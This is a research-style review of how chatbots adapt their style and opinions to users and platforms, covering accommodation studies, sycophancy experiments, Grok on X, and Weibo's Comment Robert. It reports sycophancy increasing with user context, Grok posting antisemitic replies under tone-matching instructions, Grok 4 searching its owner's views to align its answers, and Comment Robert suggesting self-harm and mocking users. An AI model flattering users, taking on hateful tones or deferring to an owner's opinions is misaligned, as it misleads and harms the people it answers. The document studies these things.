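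Researchers could estimate the two rates in the denominator by asking the original model to play each author. In the cover-letter example, contempt rises by about 17 percentage points out of a possible 49, so the hostile author's weight has risen by about 34 points. If the gain is similar in threads, the training has changed the model's character in general. If it is 34 points in threads but near zero for cover letters, the model has learned a voice that it uses only in platform-like settings. The correction assumes that training changes how much weight each author gets but not what each would write, which is only roughly true.

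The civil platform's copy would show how much of any change is a side effect of the extra training.

Researchers could separate style from attitude by rewriting the posts before training, much as Park and colleagues did with Reddit comments. One version of the training set could contain the forum's contempt in formal prose, and another could contain friendly advice in the forum's slang. If the slang version made a model contemptuous toward strangers, the style alone would have produced the attitude, but the slang would be harmless if only the formal version had that effect.

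Researchers could also add and remove platform cues one at a time. If the model's character has changed everywhere, putting a hashtag or a username in front of a cover-letter request shouldn't matter much. A sharp jump in contempt would mean that the model had already learned a hostile voice, which the cue triggers. People who use the chatbot only in the platform's own threads couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the cues are always present there. The difference would appear once the company put the same model into another product, such as an email program.

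## How models adapt to the person they are answering

A chatbot can match a user without any change to its weights, because the user's words are part of the text it continues. A message full of slang makes slang more likely in the reply, but not in the reply to the next person.

Blevins and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from pretraining on complete documents, many of which have a single author. Someone who has written three sloppy sentences will probably write a fourth, so a model predicts such documents better if it continues in the same style. It may then continue a user's message somewhat as if the same person were still writing. Fine-tuning on requests and answers should weaken the tendency, since the style of the answers varies little with who is asking.

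### Taking over one side of a dialogue

To measure this, Blevins and colleagues had models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues from three English collections, which covered everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. Each model read the first five turns, then wrote the sixth and every second turn after it. The team tested four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, in base and instruction-tuned versions, which gave 16 models and 48 pairings of model and collection.

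In 38 of the 48 settings (79.2%), the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original human reply did. These were all 24 settings with base models and 14 of the 24 with instruction-tuned models. In the radio interviews, seven of the eight instruction-tuned models reused fewer of the previous speaker's words than the people did.

The models also matched the length of the previous turn more closely than people did in 62.5% of the settings, but that figure is doubtful. The paper's appendix gives each model identical length scores for films and radio, to five decimal places, even though radio turns were more than four times as long. This is probably a copying error, and the radio interviews account for about half of the 62.5%.

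The table gives the largest models' scores on the everyday conversations. "New words" is the share of a reply's words that did not appear in the previous turn, so a lower figure means more reuse.

| Source of the reply | New words | Function-word matching | Overlap in proper nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | 75.7% | 0.54 | 1.5% |
| Random line | 78.9% | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 67.6% | 0.57 | 1.7% |
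| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 73.0% | 0.53 | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 68.7% | 0.57 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 76.1% | 0.49 | 6.7% |

Instruction tuning reduced matching on everything except proper nouns, which the tuned models repeated far more often than people did.

Tuned Gemma even matched function words slightly less than a random line would. Blevins and colleagues trace this kind of low score to overuse of some kinds of words, such as conjunctions. A model that writes "and" in most of its replies will mismatch people who don't, even if it isn't shifting its style away from theirs. In accommodation theory, this is closer to maintenance than to divergence.

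The base models' high scores are also partly misleading. The largest base Llama used quantifiers such as "some" less often than people did, and the gap was similar whether or not the previous line contained one. Only 27% of the human lines had a quantifier, so a reply without one usually counted as a match.

The models also distinguished between the two speakers. Like the human replies, their first lines generally resembled the earlier lines of the speaker they were replacing more than the other speaker's. This fits poorly with the idea that a model treats the whole dialogue as one author's text, and it suggests that a chatbot's earlier replies in a thread could help keep its voice stable.

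### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Finishing a film scene is an unusual task for a chatbot. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations, and took up to 5,000 from each of eight languages. It applied the turn-by-turn score to function words and to 100 common nouns. The results for English were:

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
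|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | About 0.02 | About 0.10 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. ChatGPT adapted more than its users did in every language, with function-word scores ranging from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.213 on negation, while people talking to each other scored close to zero.

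The scores didn't rise consistently as conversations went on. Of 32 trends, covering both sides, both kinds of words and all eight languages, 22 were not statistically significant, and the other ten included both rises and falls.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, do report a rise, but on the users' side. They studied 1,319 longer English conversations with GPT-4o, also from WildChat. For each message, they compared its function words with those in the message it answered and with those in a random message from another conversation:

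partner-specific matching = similarity to own partner − similarity to a random partner

GPT-4o scored 0.171 in its first reply and then stayed at about 0.068. (The match with ChatGPT's score in the other study is a coincidence, since the scales differ.) Users averaged 0.037, and their score rose by about 0.004 per turn.

The users' rise in similarity came only from pronouns such as "I" and pronouns such as "you". Users said "I" less as the conversation went on, which brought them closer to GPT-4o, which rarely says it. But Chen and colleagues found a similar decline in phone calls between strangers. People may simply talk about themselves less once a conversation is under way, which would make them more like GPT-4o even if they weren't adapting to it. The two studies are also compatible, since a turn-by-turn score can stay flat while similarity grows. *Mind the Style* (2026) gives another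 reason for caution about whether users adapt, since it found that the length of people's messages did not depend on which of two styles a chatbot used.

ChatGPT probably does adapt more than its users, but the exact size of the difference is less certain. A turn-by-turn score can't exceed the share of messages that lack the feature being measured. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the median message was 18 tokens for users and 271 for GPT-4o. If 95% of a chatbot's long messages contain an article, its users can't score above 0.05 for articles, however closely they follow it. Chen and colleagues' measure has no such ceiling, and it also put the model at nearly twice the users' level.

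The noun scores are the hardest to interpret because an answer often has to reuse the question's nouns. For example, an answer about recovering a deleted file needs the word "file". People giving technical support also have to reuse nouns and scored only about 0.10, but their chat messages are short and have less room for repetition. Subject matter also affects function words. In Chen and colleagues' data, users' partner-specific matching was 0.055 in conversations about code and 0.018 in conversations that fit none of the topic categories.

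Both studies also rely on old models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one, and mainly GPT-4o in the other.

### Newer models and dialect

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested more recent models with a design that largely solves the topic problem. They wrote 287 requests and then rewrote each one in six varieties of English, including British English, African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, as well as in informal and formal Standard English. A user might mention a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies" in one version and "who keeps dragging me" in its twin. Since the twins ask for the same thing, a difference in the replies should come from the wording. To exclude simple repetition, the researchers ignored any run of four words that the reply shared with the request. They then calculated:

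convergence ratio = (dialect in replies to the dialect version − dialect in replies to the standard version) / (the same difference between the requests)

A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the user's dialect made no difference.

Five deployed chatbots mostly kept to Standard English however the user wrote. The ratio was at most 0.009 for African American English, at most 0.053 for informal English, and 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling. The main exception was Nigerian Pidgin, at 0.116 to 0.502, possibly because models treat it as a separate language. The overall pattern is again maintenance, because a model that grew more formal in response to a casual user would have a clearly negative ratio.

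OLMo-2 7B could use features of African American English but rarely did so without being prompted. It used them at 57% of their rate in authentic text when asked to, and at about 1% otherwise.

Post-training accounts for much of the decline. In OLMo-2 7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training. Kou and colleagues compared training stages in ten open model families and found that preference training made all ten match informal English less. This agrees with the difference Blevins and colleagues found between base and instruction-tuned models.

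Preference training may also treat dialects unequally in ways that aren't visible in the replies. Kou and colleagues measured how much this training changed the probability of a reply in the user's dialect compared with the same reply in Standard English. After they adjusted for how likely each reply had been before training, training favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. In the analysis they had planned in advance, the effect was clear in only two.

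They also tried to train a small model to match users' dialect by adding preference examples in which the better answer used the user's dialect. Nothing changed until these made up a third of the examples, when the model matched more but also began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English. This side effect is important for a platform's chatbot because training meant to make the model follow each user changed how it wrote to everyone. Adding examples that penalized answers for using dialect when the user hadn't, or for using more of it than the user had, raised matching without a detectable increase in this problem.

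These results don't contradict the ChatGPT logs, because the two concern different features. A chatbot can pick up a user's nouns and negations and still answer in its own standard prose. On a platform, it may repeat the names and terms people are arguing about without sounding much like those people.

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a similar split in 148,484 conversations between people and AI in mainland China and Hong Kong. About 77% converged in meaning, while about 57% diverged in language. The model needn't be the cause of that divergence. If a user starts with full sentences and ends with two-word commands while the chatbot keeps writing paragraphs, their language will diverge even though only the user has changed.

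### From wording to opinion

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user too readily. It can be a form of convergence in opinion only if the model's answer depends on who is asking, so a model that tells everybody they are right is not adapting to the user.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared answers given with and without knowledge of the user. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if another model found no suggestion in it that the person had done anything wrong.

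The models wrote some answers with access to a student's full conversation history, and others with only a short profile distilled from it. The table shows the share of answers that were sycophantic when the models had neither, and the change in percentage points when they had the history or the profile.

| Model | No context | With conversation history | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
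| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile contained less information than the history it came from, but it had a much larger effect on three of the models. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. If so, the operator caused much of the effect. Some of the effect may not have involved the user at all, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points, after reading long conversations that had nothing to do with the student.

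A separate test came closer to measuring opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each described policies the US government could adopt on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how well each answer reflected their political views. Access to the history made no significant difference to the ratings overall. But answers scored roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when the model could accurately infer the student's politics than when it couldn't.

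That condition may be easier to meet on a social platform than in a homework chat, because people often state their politics outright in their posts. If most of a platform's users lean the same way and its chatbot has access to their posts, the chatbot's answers could lean that way too. The effect in the experiment was modest, though, and GPT-5.1 shows that a model needn't become more agreeable when it has more information about its user.

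### Hostile users

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had people label 2,000 Reddit threads, along with replies generated by GPT-3 and DialoGPT, two models that predate today's assistants. DialoGPT was trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they replied to, but only 13% of the others. Both models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

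Baheti and colleagues suspect that selection explains the human figures, because people may avoid replying to an offensive comment unless they agree with it. Suppose 1,000 people read such a comment and 100 of them agree. If half of those 100 reply, but only 5% of the other 900 do, the thread gets 50 replies that agree and 45 that don't. A model trained on the thread learns from replies that agree 53% of the time, although only 10% of readers agreed. It learns to imitate the people who replied, whose opinions may be far from those of the platform's users as a whole.

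The results also show that avoiding profanity doesn't rule out offensive opinions. DialoGPT's developers had filtered out threads containing offensive phrases, and the model rarely swore, but it could still insult people and agree with insults. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies.

Facebook trained another chatbot, Blender, on Reddit and then on polite conversations. When annotators judged replies to 250 offensive threads, they found 13.6% of Blender's replies offensive, compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's. But Blender agreed with the offensive comment more often (26.0% of cases compared with 21.2%), typically with friendly openings such as "I know right?" It also disagreed twice as often (14.4% compared with 7.2%), so it was more likely to take a side in general.

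Today's assistants have had much more safety training, so these rates are weak evidence of how they behave. Hostile text in a prompt can still affect newer models. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models that were asked to simulate social media users and given toxic tweets as examples tended to write replies more toxic than the examples. Those models were playing a role, which makes imitation much more likely than when a chatbot answers as itself. But Migliarini and colleagues observed that Grok, answering as itself, occasionally took on a hostile user's tone.

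### One user or the whole platform

A chatbot that only ever matches individuals can look as though it has absorbed a platform's culture. Suppose a chatbot uses slang in 20% of its replies to people who write in slang and in 2% of its replies to people who write formally, wherever it is deployed:

| Platform | Replies to slang users | Replies to formal users | Slang users | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
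| A | 20% contain slang | 2% contain slang | 80% of users | 16.4% contain slang |
| B | 20% contain slang | 2% contain slang | 10% of users | 3.8% contain slang |

The model uses more than four times as much slang in its replies on platform A as on platform B, although it treats each kind of user the same on both. Someone who compared only the overall rates might conclude that it had developed a different persona on each platform.

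One remedy is to compare replies to similar users and give each group the same weight on both platforms:

platform effect = Σ share of group × (rate on A − rate on B)

In the example, the effect is zero. If formal users instead received slang in 10% of replies on A but still in 2% on B, the model's matching of individual users couldn't explain the difference. People who write unlike the rest of their platform are therefore the most informative to study.

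Chen and colleagues' comparison with random partners helps show whether the chatbot is matching individuals or the platform's general style. If its replies on A resemble the person being answered more than they resemble random users of A who discuss the same subject, the chatbot is matching individuals. If they resemble both equally but still sound like A, individual matching is a poor explanation. Comparing the replies with random users of B would not distinguish the two explanations, because a chatbot that copies each user of A will also resemble A's users in general.

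Even similar users may differ in ways a word count misses, so an experiment is better. Researchers could post the same neutral question from new accounts on both platforms, with no conversation history or stored profile for the chatbot to use. They would also have to control the thread, because a polite question on a social platform often sits beneath a dozen rude posts, all of which may be in the model's context. They could measure the effect of those posts by asking the question in both a civil thread and a hostile one. If replies to the same question in identical threads still differed between platforms, the cause would have to be something else, such as the chatbot's training, its system prompt or other posts it had retrieved.

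## Grok on X

Grok could pick up X's habits in several ways. Its developer trains it on X posts, it can search newer posts before it answers, and it replies in public threads under instructions that the developer has often changed. The developer was called xAI until the summer of 2026, when it became SpaceXAI, and by September it was publishing as SpaceXSI (2026).

### Training on posts

EU law requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated August 12, lists X posts among the text used in pretraining and gives X as an example of the sites that may account for the largest share of the pages the company crawled. xAI's first version, dated July 8, mentioned only "social media posts".

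Neither version gives X's share of the text, so X posts could be a trace of Grok's training text or a large part of it. The company ticked a box for more than 10 trillion tokens, which has no upper limit. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the same box also covers an open model with only three billion parameters. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosure of the main sources of data from its own products.

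The posts used to train Grok aren't a random sample of X. *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025), from the Swiss data protection authority (FDPIC), notes that users can object to the use of their public posts in training. X also leaves out private accounts. If people who opt out write differently from people who don't, Grok learns from a skewed sample of the platform's posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether training on EU users' public posts was lawful.

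SpaceXAI's training data included text from its own models, such as Grok 4.3, and material from employees and tutors. A habit that one version picked up from X or elsewhere could therefore pass to the next through the text the earlier version wrote. Grok 4.6, which reached the EU market on August 12, 2026, is Grok 4.5 with more post-training. The only new source the company names for that stage is anonymized data from Cursor, a coding tool.

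### Instructions and public replies

Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, often under 450 characters long, according to PolitiFact. That length alone makes Grok's replies look more like posts. People can also use Grok as a private chatbot, and the company has written separate system prompts for the chatbot and the reply account.

Besides the thread, Grok may see the results of a live search, which it can decide to run on X or the wider web. X may also share a user's profile, posts and interests with Grok's developer to personalize Grok's answers. A user's habits could therefore influence a reply even when the question is neutral.

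xAI published many of its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One version told the reply account that it was "extremely skeptical", as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. But the collection has become dated. When SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed other projects with updates from September 2026, the prompts had last changed on November 18, 2025, almost eight months before Grok 4.5 came out. They are good evidence about Grok in 2025 and weak evidence about Grok now.

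### The July 2025 failure

On July 8, 2025, @grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's replies on X that afternoon. Late on July 11, the company apologized and explained the cause in a thread on Grok's account, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported.

According to that statement, an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally added a set of old instructions to @grok's prompt, where they stayed for about 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran *ablations*, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025), who writes a blog about language models, quoted from the thread:

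- Grok should speak bluntly and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
- It should work out a post's tone, context and language, and write its reply to match.
- It should answer "just like a human" and hold people's interest, without repeating what the post already contains.

xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values. They also made it reinforce whatever users had already drawn out of it, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. The company singled out the instruction about tone and context, which had led Grok to go along with offensive posts when it should have refused.

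Grok replied hatefully to hateful posts because xAI had told it to match the post it was answering. The same instruction should have made Grok gentle in a gentle thread, so it tied Grok's tone to individual posts rather than to the usual tone on X. The instruction worked without any retraining, and xAI's remedy was to delete it.

xAI's statement is less complete than a published experiment because it gives no figures for how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. xAI also had a commercial reason to blame old code rather than the model it was selling. Another provocative instruction was in force at the time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, which reports on an analysis by the newspaper, links the outburst to an instruction to be "politically incorrect" that xAI had added to the regular prompt by July 6. Removing the old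 lines one by one could show that they were necessary for the outburst, but the newer instruction might have been necessary too.

The published prompts would not have settled this. Willison noticed that one of the three lines xAI blamed, the one about offending people, didn't appear anywhere in the prompts' history, so anyone who tested Grok with only the published text would have missed it.

The ablations also leave open how much the training data contributed. xAI stressed that the faulty update was independent of the underlying model. That is true of the update, but the model still wrote the replies. Suppose that, in a hateful thread, the three lines multiply the odds of a hateful persona by 100. One model starts with a 0.1% chance of adopting that persona, and another starts at 1% because it trained on more hateful posts:

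| | Without the lines | With the lines |
|---|---|---|
| Less hateful training text | 0.1% | 9% |
| More hateful training text | 1% | 50% |

Removing the lines nearly eliminates the problem in both models, so an ablation would correctly identify the lines as a cause. It wouldn't show that the training text had made one model more than five times as likely as the other to turn hateful. To measure that effect, xAI would have to give the same lines and threads to a copy of Grok trained without X posts.

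The company also reported that no other service using Grok was affected. Those services hadn't received the old instructions, but most also weren't answering hostile threads on X, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the audience.

### Looking up the owner's opinion

A different kind of convergence appeared the same week. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. It searched X for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, who owns the company, and then answered "Israel". Its visible reasoning included a note that it was checking whether Musk's views could guide the answer.

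The behavior wasn't consistent. Willison had seen examples of it from two other people, but also a case in which Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked who "one" should support, rather than who Grok supported, Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides, so asking for its personal opinion seems to have mattered.

Grok 4's system prompt didn't mention Musk's views. It instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Willison guessed that Grok had connected the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and so looked up Musk's opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15, saying Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what Musk or the company had said to align itself with them.

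If the search changed the answer, Grok was converging toward one person, Musk, and X's users as a group had no more influence than if he had published his views in a newsletter. But the search might not have changed the answer, and checking would require asking the question many times with the search blocked and comparing the answers.

xAI responded by changing the prompt. It told Grok to base answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. That last part also addressed another problem. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about it calling itself "MechaHitler". A joke about the chatbot had become part of how it described itself, without any further training.

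A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) instructs the model to rely on its existing knowledge of its identity over search results and to reject any vulgar Grok posts it finds. The prompt also allows it to ignore a user's attempt to force a partisan answer to a political question. Unlike the older July instructions for @grok, which called for reflecting a post's tone, these instructions for the Grok 4 assistant direct it to resist some platform content.

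### What people ask of it

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) examines 41,735 English-language exchanges with @grok between August and November 2025, sampled across the hours of the day in proportion to how often people called it. In the last week of August alone, people asked @grok for a reply in more than 7.1 million posts. Over the whole study, Grok replied to about 62% of requests.

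Half of the exchanges involved a request for information, 21.7% involved fact-checking, 18.9% involved a request for support in an argument, and 13.5% involved a debate with Grok itself. An exchange could count in more than one category. The team then had a language model assign Grok a single role in each exchange. The most common role was "Oracle", a general source of information, at 34.6%. But in 42.8% of exchanges, Grok was either judging a disputed claim or on one side of the dispute, which is much rarer in private chats.

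X's culture of argument affects what Grok does because users keep asking it to settle disputes. Spending a lot of time on disputes doesn't mean Grok has become argumentative.

Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in Grok's conduct in those disputes. Grok often defended its answers when users objected, and it apologized and changed its view when it found a mistake, such as having relied on a source it considered biased. They based this on reading roughly a thousand exchanges and did not count how often Grok gave in. But in 12.2% of the full sample, Grok's role was "adversary", which generally meant that it had taken a position against the user, something a chatbot that simply adopted the opinion of whoever tagged it would rarely do.

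The users Grok opposed were unrepresentative of X as a whole. Grok was an adversary in 16.9% of exchanges with users whose profiles emphasized patriotism and conservatism. These users also called on it for support in 30.5% of exchanges, compared with 19.4% overall. Some of them accused it of serving left-wing ideology or the mainstream media. That is surprising if Grok has absorbed the platform's views, but these users may be a minority of the people whose posts it was trained on.

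### How often it turns abusive

@GROKSET, Migliarini and colleagues' collection of Grok threads, covers March to early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, mostly for obscenity or casual rudeness. It found no threats and no attacks on anyone's identity.

The 0.09% figure for identity attacks looks doubtful because the period includes July 8, when @grok posted enough antisemitic replies to cause an international scandal. Migliarini and colleagues warn that moderators may have removed the worst posts before the researchers could collect them. They also sampled fewer conversations in July than in most other months, and the classifier could have missed some cases. The figure is therefore a minimum, and it is least reliable for incidents like the one on July 8.

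Three annotators read all the flagged replies and found that Grok was rarely abusive without encouragement. In some cases, users had asked it to play a character. One user asked it to translate an Indian message of condolence about floods in Nepal in the style of Snoop Dogg, with added curse words, and it did. In other cases, Grok matched a user's profanity or aggressive slang.

This shows what tended to come before a toxic reply, but not how often an abusive user gets one. The percentage implies that Grok posted roughly 407,000 replies. If 5% of them answered abusive posts, that would be about 20,000. Even if 200 of those were flagged, only 1% of Grok's replies to abuse would have been toxic. The annotators didn't review abusive posts that drew a polite answer, so the real rate could be quite different. The study also gives no toxicity rate for the people in the same threads, so Grok's toxicity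 can't be compared with theirs.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between threads, Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. The researchers suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity put people off. A simpler explanation for the fewer replies is that a satisfactory answer often ends the conversation.

Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes in @GROKSET but only 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' sample, where three-quarters had none after 48 hours. The two teams measured likes at different times, but @GROKSET probably also contains far more popular threads. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favor busy or controversial conversations. Grok's behavior in those conversations may not be typical of the replies that hardly anyone sees.

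### Political lean

The best test of how Grok's instructions affect its answers comes from the New York Times, which put 41 political questions to Grok through the API and repeated them with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May 16 prompt. Under the July 6 prompt, which told it to be politically incorrect, it named the left.

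By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). An instruction can therefore shift a model's politics quickly, but not always in the intended direction.

The reporters also tested a version for businesses that comes without these instructions. The Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comes close to comparing Grok on X with the same model elsewhere, and it suggests that the instructions caused the slant. If training on X had given Grok the platform's politics, the slant should have remained without them. A set of 41 questions could still miss a small effect from training, and the comparison didn't include the posts that @grok sees in a real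 thread.

Fortune (2025) reported that users complained of a shift to the right after xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Musk, by contrast, had criticized Grok for "parroting legacy media". Before the new instructions, Grok's training, including on X's posts, had not made it agree with the platform's owner.

Tests published in 2026 disagree about where Grok stands. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that puts it with the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it the only right-leaning model among eight. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play scenarios and a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, with a standard deviation of 30.8 over 20 scenarios:

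standard error = 30.8 / √20 ≈ 6.9

Grok's average is only about one standard error from zero, so the test can't establish that Grok leans right. But its average is almost four standard errors below the next lowest model's, so Grok probably does differ from the others. Its answers also varied nearly four times as much as most models' did, so the average describes Grok poorly, and different tests could easily place it on different sides of zero.

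*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from Sweden's 2026 election. Grok's answers had the lowest average correlation with those of the other models, at 0.627. The table shows some of the propositions where it stood out, with positive scores for support and negative scores for opposition:

| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
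| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

On four of these five, the other models leaned the same way as Grok but less strongly, so Grok stands out here partly for how firmly it takes a side.

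Something similar appears in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the company's model writes. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half of the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The politicians' own ideology explained the difference, with biographies of the most conservative moving further right and those of the most liberal moving further left. If the model had adopted one camp's opinions, both groups should have moved in the same direction.

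The newer results involve later versions of Grok than the Times tested, so they could reflect changes in its training as well as its instructions. They also compare Grok with other models or with Wikipedia, but researchers would have to compare its answers with the opinions of X's users to show that its politics came from X.

### Whose voice it has

Grok sounds most like other assistants in its ordinary replies. It mostly answers questions and checks facts in a tone that Migliarini and colleagues call neutral, and users complain that it is wordy. When it departs from that voice, the explanation is often more specific than X's culture. Instructions shifted its political answers in 2025, and most of the toxic replies that annotators read came after a user was abusive or asked it to play a character. On July 8, Grok had an instruction to match the tone of posts, and the threads it was replying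 to were hateful.

The case that X's users as a group shaped Grok's persona is weaker. Grok can write like them, and training on their posts may have made it better at that, but the same is true of many models trained on a lot of social media. Research on @grok so far has counted topics, roles and toxic replies. Those counts don't show whether its everyday grammar and word choice are closer to those of X's users than to ChatGPT's.

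Even Grok's cheekiness may come from the company's design. X says Grok was inspired by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and JARVIS, the computer assistant in *Iron Man*.

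## Four other chatbots and the platforms they were built for

Weibo, one of China's largest social platforms, has a chatbot that many users find sarcastic, and some of them think it learned the sarcasm from their posts. Like Grok, it trained on its platform's text and comments in public there. Three older chatbots also became known for how they behaved on particular platforms:

| Chatbot | Where it talked | What it learned from | What its maker wanted | How it behaved |
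|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment Robert, since 2023 | Comments on Weibo | Weibo text | More activity from ordinary users | Playful and slangy, sometimes cruel |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | 4chan's /pol/ board | 134.5 million /pol/ posts | An imitation of the board | As offensive as the board |
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter | Users' messages, at least in part | Chat with Americans aged 18 to 24 | Racist within hours |
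| XiaoIce, since 2014 | Chinese social networks | Real conversations | Good small talk | Joking and sympathetic |

### Comment Robert on Weibo

Weibo's Comment Robert, whose name plays on the word "robot", replies to users without being asked. Any public post of more than ten characters could draw a reply within seconds, according to *为了在评论区里找个活人，人类对AI宣战了*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). The article dates the bot's launch to July 2023, while Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI 'Comment Robot' to boost engagement* (2024) dates its first appearance to December 2023.

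Weibo said in a question-and-answer post on January 24, 2024, that Robert was meant to get ordinary users to post more. It apologized to those the bot had offended and warned that it might still make offensive comments during training. Xu Dongni, who runs Weibo's interaction products, later told a newspaper that many people pour out their feelings on Weibo and get no likes or comments, and that with Robert they would get at least one reply.

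The January post also promised that Weibo would train Robert only on publicly available data, which leaves open how much of it came from Weibo. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing a 2024 interview with Weibo's AI team, that Robert was trained on a large amount of Weibo text, which lets it talk the way Weibo users do.

Chen and colleagues studied replies by the chatbot Robert that users had submitted to an account called the Robert Victims Alliance. They collected about 4,100 submissions from 2024 and kept 3,946. The replies were mostly gentle and playful, with a lot of current internet slang. Their average scores for toxicity and insults were also low on Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic.

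*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses Perspective's definition of a toxic comment, which is one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of a discussion. Chen and colleagues suspected that this definition missed something, so they read replies that had upset people despite low toxicity scores. Some were cruel jokes. When a user complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades or tattoo needles, an early version of Robert cheerfully suggested another means of self-harm. Other users felt mocked because Robert kept overpraising unremarkable posts. In a milder example from Global Voices, a user wrote that they would be in their grave by the time anyone saw the post, and Robert answered "Good good good."

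"Good good good" contains no rude words and is hurtful only under that particular post, so a tool that checks for rude wording will miss it. The classifier that scored Grok's replies could also have missed this kind of harm.

Robert may have learned replies like this from jokes on Weibo rather than from cruelty. People often say online that they are dead when they mean embarrassed or tired, and a friend might well answer "good good good". A model could pick up that joke from thousands of harmless exchanges and then cause harm with it because it fails to detect when someone is serious. The models that wrote Reddit comments on Covid-19 news had a similar problem with sarcasm.

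The submissions can't show how often Robert upsets people, because users chose what to send to an account for its "victims". Suppose 100 of every 10,000 replies are disturbing, and people submit 10% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. The account would receive ten disturbing replies and about ten others. Half of the collection would be disturbing, compared with 1% of what Robert wrote. The same bias makes the scarcity of open insults stronger evidence that Robert rarely wrote them, since people would presumably have submitted those eagerly. But Chen and colleagues warn that their tools perform poorly on informal Chinese, so they may have missed some insults.

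### Where Robert's manner came from

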